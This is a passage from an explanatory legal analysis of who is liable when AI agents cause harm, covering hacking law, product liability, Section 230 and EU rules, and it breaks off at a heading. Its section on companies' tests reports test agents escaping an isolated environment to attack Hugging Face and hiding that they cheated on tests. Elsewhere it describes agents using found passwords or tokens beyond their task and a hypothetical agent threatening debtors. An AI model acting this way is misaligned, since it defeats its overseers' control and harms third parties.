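The Ninth Circuit refused in September to reconsider its decision, and the case continues in the trial court. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its user terms of service. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, such as their servers) as claims a site might still bring.

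Those claims can succeed when hacking claims fail. LinkedIn tried to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying public data was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. But later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

The decision also leaves room for a different result with a more autonomous agent. The Assistant acts on a task the user gives it. An agent that runs on a schedule, as OpenClaw does, may choose a site its user has never heard of and visit it while the user is asleep. It would be much harder to call that agent a navigational aid, even if its requests still came from the user's computer.

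Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each platform does to help its users, and to treat the platform as the visitor if it does too much. He compares the ruling with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG to avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. Perplexity helped its users in a different way, and the ruling doesn't specify how much help makes a platform the visitor. Goldman warns that this uncertainty will produce inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

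### Moving the exposure without moving the control

A platform can build the same agent in several ways. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to reorder paper from a supplier whose site bans AI agents:

| Design | Computer that contacts the supplier | Likely visitor under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning | Who chooses the clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser on the shopkeeper's computer, instructions from the platform's servers (Comet) | The shopkeeper's | The shopkeeper | The model, on the platform's servers |
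| Browser in the platform's data center | The platform's | Undecided, but the platform is much more exposed | The model, on the platform's servers |
| Open-source agent on the shopkeeper's computer, with a rented model | The shopkeeper's | The shopkeeper | The model, on the provider's servers |

The first two designs could use the same model and system prompt and click the same buttons. But the platform can make the shopkeeper the legal visitor by moving the browser from its data center to the shopkeeper's computer, even though its servers still direct the visit.

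The shopkeeper probably hasn't committed a crime by using their own account to buy paper. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't exceed their authorized access by using it for an improper purpose. The shopkeeper's main risk is contractual. The supplier can close the account or sue for breach of its terms, even if the shopkeeper never saw the refusal it sent to the platform. The shopkeeper is also unlikely to know whether the agent identifies itself to the supplier, because the platform decides that.

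The contracts between the shopkeeper and the platform can make this worse. If the supplier sues the platform instead, an indemnity as broad as the one in Anthropic's consumer terms could make the shopkeeper pay for the platform's defense. The supplier also loses the chance to stop the agents with a single court order against the platform, which could cover every user. To enforce its terms of service against 50,000 customers, it would have to find and pursue them separately.

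Running the browser on the user's computer has real benefits, since the user can watch the agent work, take over the mouse and keep their passwords off the platform's servers. But the ruling depends on where the browser runs, not on these protections. A platform that hides every click from the user would be treated the same as one that shows them all, as long as the requests left from the user's machine. A better test for civil liability would be who chose the action, who knew the site had refused and who could have stopped the agent. Under that test, Perplexity would share responsibility for the visits to Amazon.

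### When nobody intended the break-in

The CFAA is also hard to apply to agents because it requires intent. Suppose the agent in the invoice case finds one of the customer's passwords in an old email, logs in to the customer's accounting system to check whether anyone has approved the invoice, and copies 900 payment records. The coding agent at PocketOS similarly used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

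If the browser ran on the business's computer, the business would be the visitor under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. But the business did not know about the login, so it did not intentionally access the system. The platform and the provider can also argue that they did not know about the login, and that their computers never contacted the customer's. The agent chose to log in, but it is a tool and can't commit the offense. So perhaps no one committed the offense, even though the customer was hacked in the ordinary sense of the word.

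The result changes if the business knew what its agent was doing. A business that told its agent to use the password would be liable, and one that discovered the login and let the agent continue might be too. The user's knowledge likewise matters in the gym waitlist incident, where accounts differ on what Andrew asked for and when.

According to Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes, federal prosecutors have to show that defendants knew, at the time of access, why it was unauthorized. One part of the CFAA punishes reckless damage, but only if the person accessed the computer intentionally. A victim who sues under the CFAA also has to show a violation, so civil claims have the same gap. Negligence claims don't require intent, but they face the difficulties that the customer had with the threatening emails.

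### The break-ins during AI companies' tests

In 2026, AI companies' own tests led to several break-ins for which no outside user was responsible. The best known involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 21, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

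Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. So even if a court attributed the models' aims to the company, those aims might not amount to an intention to enter a real system without permission.

In these tests, one company was the model provider, platform and user, so it is clear who ran the agents. But lawyers disagree about whether anyone broke the law. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Nobody at the companies had directed or suggested the hacks.

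Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite at the Senate hearing. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession. US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do on the job. But an employee who breaks into a system has the necessary intent, and when a company uses software instead, there may be nobody with that intent. Ohm's comparison is a strong argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that the companies violated existing law. He accepts that having to prove intent can limit the use of hacking laws.

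The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that the first company whose agents broke into a system could plead ignorance, but that after several break-ins, a company knows what its agents can do. This argument works well for proving carelessness but less well for proving intent. Suppose a company's agents do a million jobs a month and one in 100,000 ends in a break-in. The company can expect about ten break-ins a month but doesn't know which computers its agents will enter or when. A court could call that reckless, but it would have to stretch the statute to call each break-in intentional.

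A lawsuit may show how far California's law reaches. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The group isn't asking for damages, but wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The defense that worked for Perplexity is of little use to OpenAI, because OpenAI can't say that an outside user was the one accessing the systems.

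### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap by amending the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would create criminal and civil liability for both the operators and the developers of agents that hack. As 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes it, the bill has three main parts:

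- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers for hacking offenses under the CFAA, including conspiracies and attempts.

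The rule for developers would be the bigger change. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could commit a hacking offense without intending any hacking. After the break-ins of 2026, the leading AI companies could hardly deny knowing that their agents can hack, so most cases against them would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. That would give them a reason to test how agents behave when they find a stray password, and to record the results.

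How much the bill would demand of users depends on its exact wording. 葉's account requires an operator to know what the agent would do. Hawley said that users would be liable for "reckless deployment", as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports, and recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk. In the example of the accounting system, the difference could decide the case:

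| Party | CFAA today | The bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Probably not liable, since it did not know about the login | Not liable if the bill requires knowledge; possibly liable for recklessness if it had ignored earlier warnings |
| Platform | Probably not liable, for the same reason | Depends on whether it counts as an operator, a developer or both |
| Model provider | Probably not liable | Liable if it counts as the agent's developer and its safeguards were not reasonable |

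The platform's position is the hardest to predict. "Operator" could mean the user who starts the agent or the company that hosts it, and Anthropic uses the word for companies that build on its models. A platform that writes the system prompt and supplies the tools could claim that the model provider is the real developer. Unless the bill assigns each role clearly, the provider, platform and user would argue over the labels before anyone examined the safeguards.

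The reported terms do not include a separate scale of penalties. Under the CFAA, a first offense carries up to one year in prison for simple unauthorized access and up to ten years for intentionally causing serious damage. Murphy's office emphasized prison in its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, and Murphy said that executives could be among those imprisoned.

The bill was at an early stage when the senators announced it on October 1, 2026. Roll Call described it that morning as upcoming, but later that day Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it. No committee vote had been reported by early December. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, who worry about falling behind China. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because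 laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

The bill would probably not help Amazon much. It targets hacking that causes damage or loss, and an agent that buys paper through a customer's own account may cause neither. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill on a user's right to delegate access to an agent.

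## Treating the model or the agent as a defective product

Unlike hacking law, which depends on what someone intended, product liability depends on whether a product was defective, and in its strict form the maker is liable even if it took every care. When Senator Hawley introduced a product liability bill for AI in 2025, he asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI system (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). One answer is that a toy car reaches the child much as it left the factory, whereas an agent's user decides what the agent is for, which accounts it can access and sometimes what personality it has.

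### What the injured person has to prove

US product law comes mainly from the states and varies among them. An injured person usually has to prove four things:

1. The thing that caused the harm is a product, and the defendant is in the business of supplying it.
2. It had a defect in its manufacture, its design or its warnings.
3. The defect caused the harm.
4. The loss is of a kind that product law compensates.

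It is uncertain whether an agent counts as a product, because courts developed product liability rules for physical goods. A hosted agent looks partly like a service, and much of what it produces is text. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. A company whose model writes a harmful email can argue that the email's text isn't a product either.

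To prove a design defect in many states, a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. This requirement brings back much of negligence law, because a court has to weigh the alternative's drawbacks. In replays of the invoice case, removing the platform's line against asking for confirmation prevented most of the harmful runs, which suggests a safer design and is evidence against the platform. Using a different model also prevented most of them, which is evidence against the model provider. The provider could answer that the other model is worse at the job, perhaps because it also refuses to send legitimate reminders.

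A claim that the warnings were inadequate would be weaker. The companies warn users at length that agents make mistakes, and a better warning would have helped the customer only if it had led the business to change its settings.

The replays also help with causation, but the fourth point could defeat the claim. Product law, like negligence law, rarely covers purely financial losses, so a customer who lost only sales could win on the first three points and still get nothing.

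### Normal use, foreseeable misuse or substantial modification

A manufacturer has to design for foreseeable uses of its product, including some misuses. It generally isn't liable for harm that arises only because someone altered the product in a way it could not have expected. Liability therefore depends largely on whether the user's settings count as foreseeable use or as an unforeseeable alteration.

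Telling an agent "Do not stop" is normal use, since persistence is a feature that agent platforms sell. Telling it to frighten late payers is misuse, but foreseeable misuse, since the companies' own usage rules forbid harassment. "Substantial modification" better describes downloading an open-weight model and retraining it to remove its refusals.

Two American proposals define the boundary in detail. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the bill Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. The table applies both, and the European Union's new product liability directive, to four things a user might do.

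| What the user does | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "do not stop" in the settings | Intended use | Ordinary configuration, which the bill expressly excludes from "substantial alteration" | Foreseeable use |
| Writes a persona that frightens debtors | Possibly intentional misuse | Ordinary configuration, though the user may share liability | Probably foreseeable misuse |
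| Connects a tool the platform does not support | A modification only if unexpected and if it changes what the agent is for | An alteration only if unforeseeable and the proximate cause of the harm | A modification only if it adds a risk the maker had not foreseen |
| Retrains an open-weight model to remove its refusals | Probably a substantial modification | Perhaps not, if the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable this | Probably a substantial modification |

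Classifying an AI system as a product affects the user as well as the manufacturer. Under the AI LEAD Act, a user who substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it can be liable as if they had developed it. Because the bill also treats any use the developer intends as proper use, developers have a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. A provider could exclude debt collection in its documentation, sell access to a company that markets invoice agents, and later accuse a business using one of those agents of misuse. The business would reply that any misuse was unintentional because it had never read the provider's documentation.

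The Future of Life Institute's bill makes it harder for a developer to blame someone else's alteration for the harm. The developer has to prove both that the alteration was substantial and that it was the proximate cause.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known US ruling on these questions concerns a chatbot whose persona a user had written. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people create characters for others to talk to. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

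On May 21, 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims for product liability and deceptive practices, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court ruled that the app could be a product and that Garcia's claims were about its design rather than its expressive content. She alleged, for example, that the app didn't verify users' ages and that its characters misled children into thinking they were real people. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, but the judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech.

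The user who wrote the persona was not a defendant, and the persona did not defeat the claim. The alleged defects were in the app and would have affected many characters. The platform in the invoice case is in a similar position if its agent can publish private data without approval under any persona. A defect that appears only with one user's strange persona would be much harder to blame on the platform.

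The theory against Google matters for model providers. Character's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and helped build it into the app. Under ordinary product law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. The judge let Garcia try to prove that Google was such a component maker and that it had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing.

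A provider that only sells access through a standard interface has a better defense than Google had. It would argue that its model works properly in many products and that it had no part in designing this one. It would be more exposed to liability if its engineers had helped the platform write the prompt or choose the tools.

Garcia never tested these theories at trial because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling therefore remains one trial court's decision that the claims could go ahead, and other courts don't have to follow it. It also concerned a death, which product liability law covers, so it gives little help to someone who has only lost money.

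### A user's persona and Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from being held liable as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider". But anyone responsible for creating or developing the information, even "in part", is also a content provider and gets no protection for it. The defendants in *Garcia* did not rely on Section 230 at that stage, so the ruling doesn't interpret it. Defendants have raised it in other lawsuits over harm from AI, according to the California Legislature.

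For an agent, the answer probably depends on what the injured person is suing over:

- **The persona itself.** If a platform displays a defamatory persona description that a user wrote, it has a strong claim to immunity.
- **Words the user dictated.** If the business writes the threat and the agent sends it unchanged, the platform resembles an email service and is probably protected.
- **Words the model wrote.** If the business writes "do not stop" and the model composes the threat, the companies behind the agent helped to create it, and immunity looks unlikely.
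- **The design.** A claim that the platform should have required approval before publication concerns its own product. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim of this kind against Snap, whose app could display a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast.

The companies' best argument is that a model is a neutral tool that turns one person's request into text. Courts have protected neutral tools, such as a search box that returns whatever the user looks for. A model contributes much more than a search box does when it adds a threat nobody requested. In a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not cover content an AI generates, though his remark was not a ruling.

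The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, argues that AI products shouldn't get the immunity social networks have had. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would go further by repealing Section 230 after two years and imposing a duty of care on AI developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

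Section 230 might also help the business, because it protects users of online services as well as the services themselves. The business could argue that the threatening email came from the companies behind the agent. That argument should fail if the business's instruction helped to produce the threat, but it is stronger for a user who gave a harmless instruction. Taken to its limit, it would let the user attribute the threat to the model and the platform attribute it to the user's instruction, so that neither counted as the speaker. The customer's best answer to both is that the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content as a source of it, so more than one party can be responsible for the same threat.

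### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive with software in mind. The new directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states apply it through their own laws. The old rules still govern earlier products, so disputes could arise over which rules apply to an agent whose model changes every few months. A substantial software update may bring an existing agent under the new rules.

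Software now counts as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, so a claim can't be defeated just because the software is sold by subscription or isn't a physical object. The platform in the invoice case is the manufacturer of the agent. The model provider can be liable as the manufacturer of a component if its model made the agent defective. It has a defense if the platform's design of the finished product caused the defect, and it would cite the line discouraging confirmation. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or an authorized representative can also be liable.

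The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption may protect volunteers who write agent software like OpenClaw, but a company that builds their code into a paid product is responsible for the code's defects. The provider that sells access to the model isn't exempt either.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its effect on other connected products and its ability to keep learning. The directive's explanatory recitals add that a manufacturer remains responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. A platform would therefore have a weak defense if it argued that it did not expect the agent's behavior.

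The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but with more help than before. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. For an agent, that evidence could include the system prompt, the tool calls and test results. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

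The rules on dividing liability also favor the injured person. If the platform and the provider are both liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither company can reduce what it owes on the ground that someone else, such as the business that configured the agent, helped cause the harm. A liability cap doesn't bind the injured person. After paying, a company can still try to recover money from others under national law or a contract, so the business's indemnity to the platform may still apply.

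The business itself is usually outside the directive. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes its manufacturer. Changing an agent's settings for one's own use doesn't normally meet that test, but heavily reworking an agent and selling it to other shopkeepers could.

### What the directive would leave unpaid

The directive would help the customer in the invoice case only if the customer had suffered the right kind of loss. It compensates natural persons, so a company gets nothing. Suppose that the customer is a self-employed decorator in the EU and that the $40,000 breaks down as follows:

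| Loss | Amount | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the decorator lost after the agent published the data | $34,000 | Outside: purely financial loss |
| A new phone number and help with removing the data from the internet | $2,000 | Outside: breach of privacy |
| Treatment and lost earnings from an anxiety disorder that the threats caused | $4,000 | Covered, because a doctor can recognize it as damage to psychological health |

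Product liability does not cover ninety percent of the loss. It would cover none of it if the threats had upset the decorator without causing a medically recognized condition. The decorator could sue the platform for the full $4,000 that is covered, even if a court thought the business was mostly to blame.

The result would differ if the agent had destroyed data instead of publishing it, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It would cover a decorator's family photographs but not their customer list. PocketOS, which lost a production database, could not have claimed under these rules, both because it is a company and because the data was professional.

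The decorator could try to recover the other $36,000 under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by breaches of its rules. The claim would probably be against the business first, since it decided why and how to use its customers' data. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

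Limits on strict liability make sense, because if every lost order counted as damage, a shop could sue the maker of an agent that had found its customers a better price. But agents mostly act through accounts, messages and payments, so much of the harm they do is financial or concerns privacy. The directive is therefore poorly designed for much of what an office agent could do wrong, though it is well designed for a software failure that injures someone.

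### Who would pay under the American proposals

The AI LEAD Act would help the customer much more, because it defines harm to include financial and reputational injury. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. They would also be strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used or misused in foreseeable ways. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, so it could cover both the platform that built the agent and the provider that trained the model. The business would be a "deployer", the bill's term for anyone who uses or operates the system.

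A deployer that has neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it can leave the lawsuit if the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the court can hold the deployer liable in its place. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), explains that the deployer can then seek repayment from the developer. This right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

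If the business runs open-source agent software with an open-weight model from a developer that no US court can reach, it could owe the customer the full $40,000 for a defect it didn't create and couldn't have found. The rule protects injured people and discourages businesses from choosing suppliers that can't pay, but a small business has little way of assessing a foreign AI company's finances. For an agent with two developers, the bill also doesn't specify whether the business must take on the platform's liability if the platform is bankrupt but the provider is solvent.

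The bill's limits on contract terms would change the effect of the $240 cap. Developers and deployers could not enforce terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the bill covers. Bars on class actions would probably be unenforceable too. The ban doesn't mention indemnities, so a platform could argue that it may still require the business to repay it, since this doesn't change the platform's own liability to the customer.

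Some of the bill's drafting needs work. Its definition of a claimant includes companies, but its list of who may sue names only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A corporate customer might therefore have to rely on an attorney general to bring the case. The bill also lets a claimant prove a design defect without showing a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, the bill does not define that term. When a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally" liable for its own portion, although that phrase normally means that each owes the whole.

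Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by the developers' agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a rule is close to what the customer in the invoice case needs, but much would depend on whether "developer" includes a platform that writes the system prompt and on which losses count.

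The Future of Life Institute has two pieces of model legislation that differ greatly in reach. Its product liability bill would treat a frontier AI model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If the model was defective, a platform or user whose conduct helped cause the harm could be jointly liable. In deciding whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the agent in time. An approval feature would be weak evidence of this if the platform's prompt discouraged the agent from using it. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

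The bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer. This would not free the business from its duty to indemnify a separate platform, unless that platform is also a frontier developer. The bill also leaves state product law to determine which types of loss are recoverable, so the customer might still be unable to recover lost sales.

The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose liability without requiring fault or a defect. It applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months. Only frontier developers would pay under the bill. Unaffiliated platforms and users would be exempt, but they could still be liable under other laws.

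| Proposal | Who pays | When | The invoice customer's $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, or a deployer that modifies or misuses the system or stands in for an unreachable developer | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or a dangerous defect | Covered if an individual suffers it and can prove the claim |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Their agents cause harm, even if they took reasonable care | Depends on the final wording |
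| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Frontier developers, with distributors and deployers that helped to cause the harm | The model is defective | Probably outside, unless state law covers financial loss |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, with or without fault | Outside |

Another federal proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, would narrow developers' liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. In return, developers would have to publish a model card (a description of the model and its limits) and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. This protection makes more sense when the user is a surgeon who can evaluate the tool than when the user is a shopkeeper who can't, and the bill would not cover the shopkeeper's agent.

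The federal bills have mixed political prospects. An executive order in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, and Leake & Andersson thought it unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both wanted developers to bear financial responsibility for safety, but under existing law. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and need a new sponsor or reintroduction.

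### The argument over strict liability

Strict liability has two main forms, neither of which requires proof of carelessness. Product liability law still requires a defect, while the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, does not. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for applying that rule to the most advanced AI.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence law may not hold a careful developer liable for a dangerous AI system. Courts look for a particular precaution that the defendant should have taken, but nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still release a dangerous system. A court is unlikely to rule that such a developer should have waited or built something else. Under strict liability, the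 developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been, so it would have to consider those alternatives itself. Weil would also allow punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes, because no developer could pay for a real catastrophe afterwards.

Weil's concern extends to agents. According to Stanciuc, he told Bloomberg that they could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Negligence law leaves a similar gap in the invoice case if the business, the platform and the provider all took reasonable care.

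Two more arguments for strict liability concern fairness and evidence. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by Factkeepers, argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that "victims can't prove what they can't see", since the evidence about training and testing is inside the developers' labs. That is true of the invoice customer, who has seen only an email and a web page. But the EU's disclosure orders and presumptions address this problem while still requiring a defect, so the lack of access to evidence doesn't require a rule of liability without one.

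One objection is that US courts generally reserve the blasting rule for activities that few people engage in and that pose a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Sending invoice reminders meets neither condition. Weil's supporters can reply that very few companies train frontier models, however many people use them. That is a good reply for a catastrophe that begins with the model, but most harm caused by office agents would still need another rule.

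A second objection is that liability without a defect still needs a way to decide which losses count. A polite and accurate reminder might lead a customer to cancel a holiday or lose a loan, and nobody should be liable for that. Product law uses the defect to separate wrongful harm from the ordinary effects of business. A law for agents could instead use Schneier's comparison with a human worker, which would cover the threats but not the polite reminder. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill avoids the problem by covering only disasters.

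Opponents also argue that liability would harm useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy, even though liability under much of the AI LEAD Act requires a failure to take reasonable care. The objection is stronger against the catastrophe bill's rule for open-weight models. A developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by versions that others had modified, even though it can't recall the files. Some developers might stop releasing such models, and whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the models are.

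Pearson (2026), in a law journal comment, proposes protecting end users of AI from negligence claims because the technology is so complex and unpredictable. This argument is persuasive for a business that wrote "do not stop" and could not see the system prompt, but much weaker for one that told its agent to frighten people. If the developer weren't liable either, protecting users would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. Strict liability for developers doesn't require excusing users. The provider could pay the injured person first and then recover a share from a business whose instructions had made the threats more likely.

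## Regulations that assign duties by role

Product liability compensates people after an agent has harmed them, while regulation can impose duties on companies before they sell or use an AI system. Most AI laws assign these duties by role, so whoever trains the model has different duties from whoever deploys it. This works best when the roles stay fixed, but they may shift with a user-configured agent because a user can change its purpose by typing a sentence into a settings box.

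The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that assigns duties by role. It entered into force in August 2024. It also covers foreign companies if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

### The three main roles in the AI Act

| Role | In the invoice case | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The model provider | Document training and testing, and inform companies that build on the model. For models with "systemic risk", also test for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
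| Provider of an AI system | The platform | Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. For high-risk systems, also manage risks, keep records, build in human oversight, and ensure accuracy and robustness | August 2, 2026, for telling people; December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for high-risk duties |
| Deployer | The business | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data, monitor, keep logs, and suspend use if a risk appears | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

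The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted in June 2026. The 2027 date applies to systems used in eight listed areas, such as education, hiring and the administration of justice. The 2028 date applies to AI in certain products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

Most of the duties on platforms and users depend on whether the system is classed as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many won't count as high-risk. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas or as a safety component of a regulated product. This test is hard to apply to an agent marketed for almost any task.

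The Act places the most capable models, whose failures could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale, in a separate "systemic risk" category. If their providers follow a voluntary code of practice, regulators presume that they comply with the Act. The code requires them to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model inside an agent with tools, not just in conversation. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and give users and third parties a way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The customer in the invoice case could use that channel, though a $40,000 loss may not count as a serious incident.

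### How Article 25 turns a user into a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of three things:

1. Putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. Substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
3. Changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

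The third matters most for agents because it doesn't require any programming. The original provider is then no longer the provider of the changed system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it had "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

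Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A lone disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the employer's role will depend largely on what the platform wrote:

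| The agent and its terms | Provider of the screening system | What the employer can demand from the platform |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent, with hiring left open or excluded only in a disclaimer | The platform; the employer is a deployer | Instructions for use |
| General-purpose agent, with hiring clearly excluded everywhere | The employer | Probably nothing under Article 25 |
| Invoice agent, with terms that don't mention hiring | The employer | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |

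The duty to help would therefore rarely apply to general-purpose agents. Either the platform has not ruled out its use in hiring and is already the provider, or it has ruled that use out and owes no help. This is fair to a platform that clearly forbade the use, but harder on an employer who never read the terms and becomes responsible for the system's safety without any right to find out how it works.

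### A private person, a small business and an employer

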